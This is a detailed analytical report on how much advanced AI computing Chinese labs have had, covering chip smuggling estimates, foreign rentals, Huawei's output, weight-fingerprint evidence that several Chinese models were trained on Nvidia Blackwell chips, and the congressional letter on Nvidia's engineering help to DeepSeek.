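Epoch averaged the two sets of results, which gave a narrower range than either had alone. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range, because this narrowing is justified only if the two estimates have independent errors, and they partly rely on the same evidence. For instance, the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times traced to Chinese dealers in 2025 may include some of the Supermicro servers.

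Epoch's statement that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute applies only to its median estimate and to chips physically in the country. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would be the majority. If China's total includes ChinaTalk's million rented H100-equivalents, the median share falls to less than a quarter.

### Other evidence on smuggling

An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and supposed cloud providers that buy large lots and send some of them on to China. The model's weakest assumption is that the few cases reported in the press are a good guide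 to how many such companies exist and how much each one orders. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Epoch's estimate of one third is compatible with this because it also covers 2025, when Epoch estimates that smugglers moved three times as much computing power as in 2024. Blackwell chips, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, had become available by then, and the halt in H20 sales gave buyers another reason to use the black market.

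The published estimates are less independent than they look. Epoch took much of its model of Chinese dealers from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's number for 2024 and simulated only 2025. CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips includes many A100s, which are slower than H100s. Epoch converted it to 103,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk counted it as 140,000. A single news story could also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

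Trade statistics offer evidence of smuggling that does not depend on dealers or detection rates. In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch's smuggling estimate, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap makes sense if smugglers hide the destination from Malaysian officials but have little reason to hide the shipments from Chinese ones, since selling these chips is legal inside China. At the prices in Epoch's other cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents.

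The method's weak point is its assumption that the missing servers contained restricted chips. Customs records also include servers without restricted chips, and two countries' figures can differ because goods travelled through a third place such as Hong Kong. The method can also miss smuggled goods. A company that listed 32 H200 servers at a Shanghai data centre had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia labelled "storage chassis", according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*.

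That data centre has also supplied some of the clearest physical evidence. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported on loan filings in which a Chinese company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported that the rack's maker, Gigabyte, traced it to a Malaysian customer who had received it as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had all the required permits and that the buyer had agreed not to resell to restricted destinations. One rack is very small compared with any of the estimates, but it confirms that Nvidia's newer chips were reaching China.

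The Information has made a much larger allegation, that a network of companies including Megaspeed moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. Reuters could not verify it, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Even if it is correct, adding the 240,000 to Epoch's 660,000 could count some chips twice, because Epoch's median already allows for undiscovered cases and some of the chips may be the ones missing from Megaspeed's sites.

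Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 or 2 times what the server makers charge. In one reported order, a Chinese buyer paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. In two of Epoch's other cases, H100 servers cost $25,000 per chip at the makers' prices. A lab that pays this premium spends more on the same GPU-hours, so its models look less efficient when efficiency is measured in dollars rather than chip time. Despite the scarcity, Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, according to a September 2024 Financial Times report cited by CNAS.

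### Rented chips in foreign data centres

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. This was generally legal when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, if the customer was not on a sanctions list and didn't use the chips for a forbidden purpose, so Epoch left rentals out of its smuggling figures. The American rule on remote access followed in November 2026.

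Chinese labs can rent chips abroad without a permanent connection to China. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, a figure it calls "the mother of all uncertainties". The largest item is ByteDance's cluster with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, in southern Malaysia. ChinaTalk added projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia, a smaller one by INF Tech with a known number of chips, and ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then multiplied the total to allow for unreported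 rentals. That multiplier is the weakest assumption. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

The estimate may also count chips that Chinese customers reserved but did not use, or used for something other than building models, such as serving TikTok's users outside China. ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over such distances. That objection is weak for a run inside one data centre, because the chips constantly exchange data with each other but rarely with China, and the engineers in Malaysia had brought their data with them. The delay would matter more if a lab combined chips in several countries for one run. Chinese rules on moving data abroad may also be an obstacle.

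Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell rental from smuggling. Renting out the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at its sites could be lawful even if the customers were Chinese, but sending the other 50,000 to China without a licence would not be. American officials put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026, citing a significant risk that it was involved in diversion. The Shanghai data centre with the Blackwell rack has ties to Megaspeed's founder, but according to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent hardware there. C4ADS (2026), an American group that researches illicit trade, says the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. None of this establishes how many of Megaspeed's chips Chinese labs used, or for what.

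### Huawei and the other Chinese chip designers

Huawei is the largest source of Chinese-designed chips. ChinaTalk credits it with 1.25 million Ascend chips since early 2024, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip division is next with around 70,000, followed by Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 25,000 to 45,000 each. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Huawei forecast $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, partly because of orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

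Huawei's output is growing quickly but remains small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 of 2025. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with about 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia's production in the same year. Huawei would be making about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), using production figures it considered very generous to Huawei, similarly estimated that the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output would be 4 percent of Nvidia's.

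Many of these chips are only partly Chinese. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. The memory is harder to replace because Chinese factories can't yet make much of the type these chips use, high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. So some of the computing power in the "designed in China" row of the table relied on foreign components.

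The memory shortage has affected what the chips can do. About half of Huawei's planned production for 2026 is the Ascend 950PR, which uses an ordinary type of memory with half the bandwidth of the 910C's. It is suited to processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. A second version, the 950DT, has faster memory, but at 8-bit arithmetic it is only about half as fast as the H100, which first shipped in 2022.

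Slow links between chips also make Huawei's 910C less suited to training. Nvidia's links are more than ten times faster than the standard connection the 910C uses, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's own network for joining 384 chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. These limits may explain why Chinese labs long avoided training on domestic chips. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, and just two of them were trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek has since used Huawei's Ascend chips for some work on its V4 model.

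### Better chips, more chips and what one lab can use

The speed of a lab's chips and the number it has are best considered separately when judging how much hardware contributed to its efficiency. A faster chip directly reduces the GPU-hours a given run takes. Pre-training V3 took DeepSeek about 2.7 million GPU-hours on H800s, and would have taken about 8.4 million on A100s at the same utilisation. The A100 figure is rough, partly because an A100 can't do the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that V3's training relied on. Even so, the H800's speed helped keep the number of GPU-hours low, along with DeepSeek's methods.

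Using more chips only shortens a training run. DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s could in principle have pre-trained V3 in about five weeks if used for nothing else, so even its oldest stock was enough for a run of that size. The company actually used about two thousand H800s, less than 2 percent of the 116,000 in China. All 116,000 working together at the same efficiency would have finished pre-training in about a day.

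The number of chips matters more for the experiments a lab runs to find methods that save computing. A company with only two thousand H800s would have had to stop its experiments for two months while it trained V3. A large stock of older or slower chips could have contributed to V3 through such experiments without adding to the reported total of GPU hours, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much its experiments depended on the A100s.

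National totals are a poor guide to how many chips any one lab had for research. The $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing over a year would rent about 8,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each, and Z.ai's $216 million would rent about 12,000. Each is less than half a percent of ChinaTalk's national estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, although Z.ai also owns hardware that its figure leaves out.

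Large technology companies probably have access to much of the rest. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received Beijing's exceptions for American chips, placed big orders with Huawei and account for the main foreign clusters in ChinaTalk's estimate. They use many of their chips to serve customers and may rent some to smaller labs.

The chips are also spread over many sites. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggled chips often arrive in small lots. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, too few to train a model like V3 reasonably quickly. Another described a single order of 2,000, about the size of the cluster that trained V3.

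## Working out which chips trained a given model

Even an exact count of the chips in China would not show which of them trained DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3, so outsiders have to work that out one model at a time. They have four kinds of evidence, which the table ranks by how well outsiders can check them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in published weights | Which chip design generated the model's starting values | No information about later training, location or ownership |
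| The lab's own disclosure | Type of chip, number of chips and hours for the whole run | The lab chooses what to reveal, and nobody else sees its logs |
| Press reports from insiders | Where the chips were and how the lab got them | Anonymous sources and no published documents |
| Statements by officials | The same, possibly from intelligence | No published evidence, and a government with a stake in the answer |

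Weight traces rank first because anyone can download the files and repeat the analysis, but they reflect only the very start of training. A detailed disclosure covers the whole run, but it is most believable when it goes against the lab's interests, and a Chinese lab has little reason to reveal that it used chips the US government didn't want it to have. Officials may be the best informed, but their claims rank last because they have published nothing that others can test.

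Many labs don't disclose which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that there is no public sign of which chips trained more than 40 percent of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform. Job adverts provide a little evidence. Epoch AI's *what we learned from 1604 chinese ai job postings* (2026) uses them to make a best guess that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large ones on them. In one advert, Z.ai states that it trained its GLM-Image model entirely on domestic chips. Most adverts show only which skills a lab wants, which isn't enough to link a particular model to a chip.

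### The allegations about DeepSeek V4

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. The report relied on six people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. They said the chips went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, and dealers later moved them to China in eight-chip servers. They also said DeepSeek wanted Blackwell chips because they have hardware that speeds up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to make its models cheaper to run.

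Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of the "phantom data centers" in the story and that it follows up on reports of smuggling. That reply does not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwells, and it could be true even if Nvidia's customers' customers were hiding such data centers from it.

On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. The chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips, and expected the company to remove technical signs of American hardware before release. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The official may have had separate intelligence or may have relied on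 the same people as The Information, so the two reports are not necessarily independent.

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24 with versions for Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, according to chinaaidispatch's *the exit*. A developer can adapt a finished model to run on Ascend whatever chips it used for training, so the Ascend version does not show which chips trained V4, although some readers took it as a sign that DeepSeek was moving away from Nvidia. DeepSeek had said that it trained V3 on H800s. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Unemployment Labs' November 2026 weight analysis, notes that disclosure in its table of models but lists none for V4.

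### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

The American government was more open about Moonshot AI. On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, publicly alleged that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely" to train its models (Kasanmascheff, *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*). Kratsios staked his reputation on the claim by making it under his own name, but he cited intelligence sources, so outsiders still could not check it.

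Others repeated the claim with more certainty. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that according to the White House, Moonshot had trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. He left out the word "likely" and the servers that Moonshot had allegedly acquired for itself. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, distinguished between the purchase and the foreign rental, which matters because the law treated them differently at the time.

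### How a chip leaves a trace in the weights

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published his analysis on November 12, 2026. He used only files the labs had released.

Before training, software fills the model with numbers that look random, a step called initialisation. A generator calculates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) confirms that PyTorch, a software framework many AI developers use, relies on a generator called Philox when it runs on a GPU. Philox suits GPUs because it can calculate any number in the sequence without first working through the earlier ones, so a GPU can calculate thousands of numbers at the same time.

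These workers are called threads, and PyTorch sets how many to use based partly on the chip's number of streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of processing units that make up an Nvidia GPU. The relevant chips in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, have 132. Blackwell's B200 and B300 have 148, and its GB200 and GB300 have 152.

The number of threads determines where each random number ends up. In DePue's simplified example with 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, it puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. Someone who knows the seed and can see where the numbers ended up can therefore work out the number of threads, and from that the type of chip.

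Training changes most of a model's starting weights but leaves some almost untouched. A model has a row of weights for every word fragment in its vocabulary, and the rows for fragments that never occur in its training text can keep their original values exactly. Other weights change but remain weakly correlated with their starting values.

To identify a chip, DePue generated the numbers that each of about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout would produce and compared them with the surviving values. He then tested the best match on weights he had kept out of the search. This guards against a match that arises by chance because the search covered so many combinations.

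Two other papers support parts of this mechanism. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which aimed to let one computer repeat another's training run exactly, found that different GPUs could generate different random numbers from the same seed when a program requested many at once. An older GPU's output began to differ from the others' at 40,961 numbers. *SeedPrints*, a study of how to trace the ancestry of language models, claims that a model's starting seed can be identified after training. Neither paper was meant to identify export-controlled chips, so DePue's final step from thread layout to chip still rests mainly on his own tests.

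### What the analysis found

Six recent models from four companies matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

| Lab | Earlier model matching Hopper | Later models matching Blackwell | Compatible chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
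| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

The matches are far too strong to be luck. DePue measured them in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds what unrelated numbers would typically give. A 7-sigma result happens by chance about once in 780 billion tries, so a search of 6 trillion tries should produce a few. He put the strongest accidental match at about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest test he reported reached 20 sigma.

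Unlike those figures, the physical tests don't depend on a statistical model of how unrelated weights behave. DePue found that DeepSeek had used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash, so the generator would have produced the same numbers for both and only the layout should differ. This made the two models unusually easy to compare. He ran unmodified PyTorch on an H100 and a B300. The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 matched closely and training had partly changed the other 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an account on the Russian technology site iXBT. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values he tested in V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match.

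For Kimi K3, DePue rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows. There is less evidence for K3 than for V4-Flash, but it is still strong. He did not report a physical test for the other four models, so their readings depend on the search and the statistics.

One other chip, AMD's MI300X, can produce the same layouts as Blackwell. DePue showed that it does so when only 148 or 152 of its 304 compute units are active. But Nvidia and AMD chips round some calculations differently, and 377 of the surviving values in V4-Flash should differ depending on which chip produced them. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's rounding and none matched AMD's. The test didn't settle the question for the other five models, but AMD is unlikely because someone would have had to switch off the same unusual number of units on every chip that created the weights. The US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China,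 so its use would raise the same policy question.

In the earlier allegations, the insiders described eight-chip servers, which is how Nvidia mainly sells the B200 and B300. DeepSeek's V4-Flash matches those chips, but V4-Pro matches chips that Nvidia mainly sells in racks of 72. If both the readings and the insiders are right, DeepSeek probably had more than one source of Blackwells. Moonshot's K3 matches the chips that Kratsios named, though the method can't distinguish a GB300 from a GB200. Moonshot may also have had more than one source, since Kimi K2.7-Code, which it posted six weeks before K3, combines Hopper-era weights with a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Unemployment Labs cites no earlier allegation against MiniMax or Ant Group, so the weights are the only evidence it offers for them.

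### From starting values to a training run

A computer can generate a model's random starting weights quickly, but training the model takes weeks or months. A lab could in principle create the starting weights on a few rented Blackwells and then train the model on a large Hopper cluster, and the traces would look the same as if it had done all the training on Blackwells.

The best argument against this comes from the method's accuracy test. DePue checked 24 models whose developers had said which hardware they used, and his result matched the disclosure every time. The models included Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. Developers mostly disclose the chips they trained on, so the agreement also suggests that labs usually start a model on the same type of chip they train it on. If one model in ten had switched chip types, a sample of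 24 would show no mismatch only about 8 percent of the time. But labs that disclose their hardware may behave differently from labs that don't, and a company with a few Blackwells and many Hoppers has more reason than most to mix them.

These models were therefore probably trained on Blackwell, but this is unproven. The case is strongest for V4-Flash, where the physical match excludes AMD and earlier reports had already described Blackwells at DeepSeek, and next strongest for K3. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz pointed out that the findings don't show that Chinese labs trained their models entirely on Nvidia chips, though his headline omits this caution. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* wrongly stated that most of the models used a mix of Hopper and Blackwell, which DePue reported only for K2.7-Code.

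A model can also inherit its pattern from an earlier model. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so six models may represent only five large training runs. A model built on Hopper-era weights will still match Hopper, even if the lab did all of the later work on Blackwell.

That limits how much anyone can conclude about the labs whose models didn't match Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Meituan claims to have trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips other than GPUs, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it. These results are some evidence that a Chinese lab could still build a competitive model in 2026 without Blackwell. They don't show that the labs used only chips they could buy legally, because the H800, the main server version of the H100 and the H200 all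 leave the same pattern, even though US rules treated them quite differently.

The same ambiguity affects DeepSeek-V3. The weights are consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s, but they would look identical if it had used H100s. They rule out Blackwell as the source of V3's starting values, and R1 began from V3's base model. So even if DeepSeek used Blackwells later, they almost certainly don't explain the two releases that made the company famous for efficiency.

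The weights also don't record where the chips were or who owned them. Even if DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells, it could have bought them through smugglers or rented them in a foreign data centre, which was generally legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026. It may also have had a legal way to buy them. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Creative Collaboration, 2026) reports that in June 2026 administration officials feared Chinese companies had legally bought Blackwell servers through foreign subsidiaries. The claim that DeepSeek's chips were smuggled still depends entirely on the insiders, and one unnamed official is the only source for their being in Inner Mongolia.

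### Outside checks and the labs' replies

Independent confirmation was limited in the weeks after publication. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results, but he didn't name them, and both companies compete with the labs in question. Soha's Vietnamese news report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* relayed a November 14 review by New Runtime, which found that the public code came with data for five sets of weights, none of them V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. DePue offered his scripts and test results to reviewers on request.

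Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the evidence strong and described Blackwell's presence in China as an open secret in the industry. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, noted that the whole finding depends on one inferred number, the thread count. If that number is wrong, there must be another explanation for why a B300 reproduces V4-Flash to the last bit and an H100 doesn't. The four companies had not commented in the coverage that The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reviewed. They could answer much of the question by publishing training logs, but logs showing Blackwell use might invite legal trouble.

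The technique may also stop working. DePue found no readable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have changed its software for ordinary reasons, or it may have removed the signs, as the American official predicted.

### How many chips a training run needed

The size of a training cluster can't be determined from a model's weights, so DePue estimated it from each model's training compute, assuming 35 percent utilisation and, for most models, a training run of two to three months.

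The published estimates differ because Unemployment Labs revised the report. One version, dated November 12, gives 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for Kimi K3 and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro, and its best estimates for all five runs total 6,600 to 9,250. Press accounts from November 13 onwards give higher numbers, which apparently come from the revised text. The iXBT article gives 4,500 chips for K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro. Barik, in The Indian Express, gives a total of about 12,000 for the five runs, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000.

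The lower estimate for K3 shows how much the assumptions matter. Two thousand chips for three months and 3,000 chips for two months both come to about 4.4 million GPU-hours. A Blackwell has roughly 2.5 times the speed of an H100, so at 35 percent utilisation those hours amount to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the compute of V3's pre-training. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter, the estimate therefore implies about 22 trillion tokens of training text. With that amount of compute fixed, the number of chips still varies widely:

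| Utilisation | One month | Two months | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 10,500 | 5,250 | 3,500 | 1,750 |
| 35 percent | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 percent | 4,200 | 2,100 | 1,400 | 700 |

Doubling the assumed length of the run halves the estimated number of chips, and so does doubling the assumed utilisation. The estimate could therefore have risen to 4,500 chips without any new evidence from the weights. For a two-month run, the rise could reflect an assumption of about 33 trillion tokens instead of 22 trillion, or utilisation of 23 percent instead of 35 percent. DePue's range for K3 in the November 12 version was 1,000 to 8,000 chips, and The Vanguard reports that he and his colleagues are not confident in their chip counts.

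DePue tested the arithmetic on DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The assumed utilisation of 35 percent is almost exactly what V3 achieved, so the test confirms only that the formula works when the assumptions are right. Moonshot's utilisation on Blackwell could be quite different.

The cost estimates carry the same uncertainty. DePue used a price of about $70,000 per chip from a Wall Street Journal report on 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance's use in Malaysia. At that price, the 4,500 chips for K3 would cost about $315 million, and the 500 to 600 he estimated for MiniMax-M3 would cost $35 million to $42 million. These are purchase prices, and a lab that rented the chips for a few months would have paid much less. MiniMax could have afforded the M3 cluster even at the purchase price, since it spent $141 million on research computing in the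 year to September 2025.

A move to Blackwell also makes GPU-hours harder to compare. V3's pre-training would have taken only about 1.1 million GPU-hours on Blackwell chips at the same utilisation, so a low number for a 2026 model is poor evidence of better methods unless the lab also discloses which chips it used.

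## What engineering help from chip makers contributed

How many GPU-hours a training run takes depends on the software as well as the chip, and a chip's maker usually knows best how to program it. If Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, Nvidia deserves some of the credit for DeepSeek's efficiency. The main public evidence is a January 2026 letter from the chairman of the House China committee. The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek had already published both phrases it quotes on training efficiency.

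### From public software to joint design

Chip makers help their customers in several ways, and only some of them would count as a separate cause of a lab's efficiency.

| Grade of help | What the chip maker provides | Separate cause of efficiency? |
|---|---|---|
| Public software | Libraries and documentation for anyone who has the chip | No, it comes with the hardware |
| Routine support | Answers to technical questions, bug fixes, checks of new models before release | Only if the lab gets more of it than other large customers |
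| Code tuning | Engineers who rewrite parts of the customer's own program to make it faster | Yes |
| Joint design | Shared decisions about the model, the training software or the chip | Yes, though it overlaps with algorithmic innovation |

Every lab with Nvidia chips can use Nvidia's public software, so that software can't explain why one lab needs fewer GPU-hours than another. Routine support from chip makers is also common, so it explains little of the difference. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), AI developers typically show major models to Nvidia and AMD before release so that the models run well on those companies' chips.

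An engineer who speeds up one lab's code raises utilisation only for that lab. Joint design could save even more compute, but it is the hardest kind of help to separate from algorithmic innovation, because an efficient model design saves the same compute whether the lab or the chip maker thought of it.

How much Nvidia's help mattered also depends on the comparison. If Meta got just as much help, Nvidia could have reduced V3's GPU-hours without making DeepSeek more efficient than Meta. Explaining the gap between the two companies therefore requires knowing which got more help. Someone deciding whether to restrict technical support for Chinese firms needs to know how V3 would have turned out without any.

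### The Moolenaar letter

The House Select Committee on China (2026) published the letter. Its chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, had sent it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on January 28, about two weeks after the new H200 rule. Moolenaar mainly wanted Lutnick to enforce the rule's ban on military users strictly, even if that meant no H200s went to China. He cited DeepSeek as an example of a customer that looked civilian but whose models the Chinese military later adopted.

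His argument about efficiency runs as follows:

- Nvidia's records describe help that its "technology development personnel" gave DeepSeek.
- V3's full training took 2.788 million H800-hours, fewer than American developers typically need for models of that class.
- Therefore, Nvidia's support allowed DeepSeek to get near-frontier performance out of H800s.

The conclusion also assumes that V3 would have taken many more hours without the support, and Moolenaar offers no evidence for that. He doesn't say what Nvidia's engineers changed, how fast the program ran before and after, or how many engineers took part. The statement that they helped is his own paraphrase of the records, and neither of the phrases he quotes about training mentions any help from Nvidia.

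Moolenaar also confuses two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, in the letter. He says the evidence shows how Nvidia let DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1", but the GPU-hours he cites are for V3. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) likewise linked the co-design to R1. A better V3 would have meant a better R1, but the letter does not cover the reinforcement learning that distinguishes R1 from V3.

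Moolenaar concedes that DeepSeek looked like an ordinary customer at the time. It was not on any American blacklist and operated openly as a civilian lab, and Nvidia treated it as a partner "deserving of standard technical support". His point is that even Nvidia could not tell which Chinese customers would end up serving the military. But the concession weakens his claim about efficiency. Elsewhere in the letter he calls the support "extensive". It can be both standard and extensive if Nvidia gives all its large customers extensive support, but then American labs presumably had it too.

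Nvidia's public reply to the letter was about military use. The company said that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters report carried in The Standard. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied in that reply that its engineers made V3's training faster. DeepSeek did not respond.

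DeepSeek and Nvidia probably worked together to some degree. A month after the letter, Reuters wrote that DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff, although it gave no details and may have been relying on the letter. Nvidia also employs engineers who help customers speed up their code, and "technology development personnel" may well refer to them. It is therefore plausible that Nvidia helped tune DeepSeek's code, but the letter's only evidence of how much this achieved is its two quotations.

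### The quotations and DeepSeek's own report

Both quotations appear in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which DeepSeek published in December 2024.

| Moolenaar's letter, citing Nvidia's records | DeepSeek's report | Place in the report |
|---|---|---|
| "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" | "our optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" | Introduction |
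| "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" | Identical | Abstract |

The quoted wording in the letter matches DeepSeek's report exactly, but the quotation doesn't include the word "our", which comes just before the first phrase in the report. DeepSeek used "our" to describe its own work.

Most likely, someone at Nvidia summarised the new model for colleagues and copied two phrases from DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek may instead have shared a draft with Nvidia, or Nvidia's staff may have helped write the report. The quotations fit all three explanations, so we can't tell from them what Nvidia added. The committee has seen records that outsiders have not, and other passages may describe the help directly, but it would then be odd that Moolenaar chose to quote these two.

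"Co-design" also has a narrower meaning in DeepSeek's papers than it seems to have in the letter, where a reader would probably take it to mean that Nvidia and DeepSeek designed something together. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), in which DeepSeek's engineers describe what they learned about hardware from V3, uses the term for fitting a model to the chips and network it runs on. For example, it applies the term to V3's limit of four machines per token.

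DeepSeek and Nvidia can't have designed the H800 together for V3 in any case, since Nvidia was already selling the chip in 2023.

### What the dates allow

Bloomberg reported that the records run from June 2024 to May 2025. That period starts about six months before V3's release and ends about four months after R1's. The Standard says only that the records cover Nvidia's activities from 2024.

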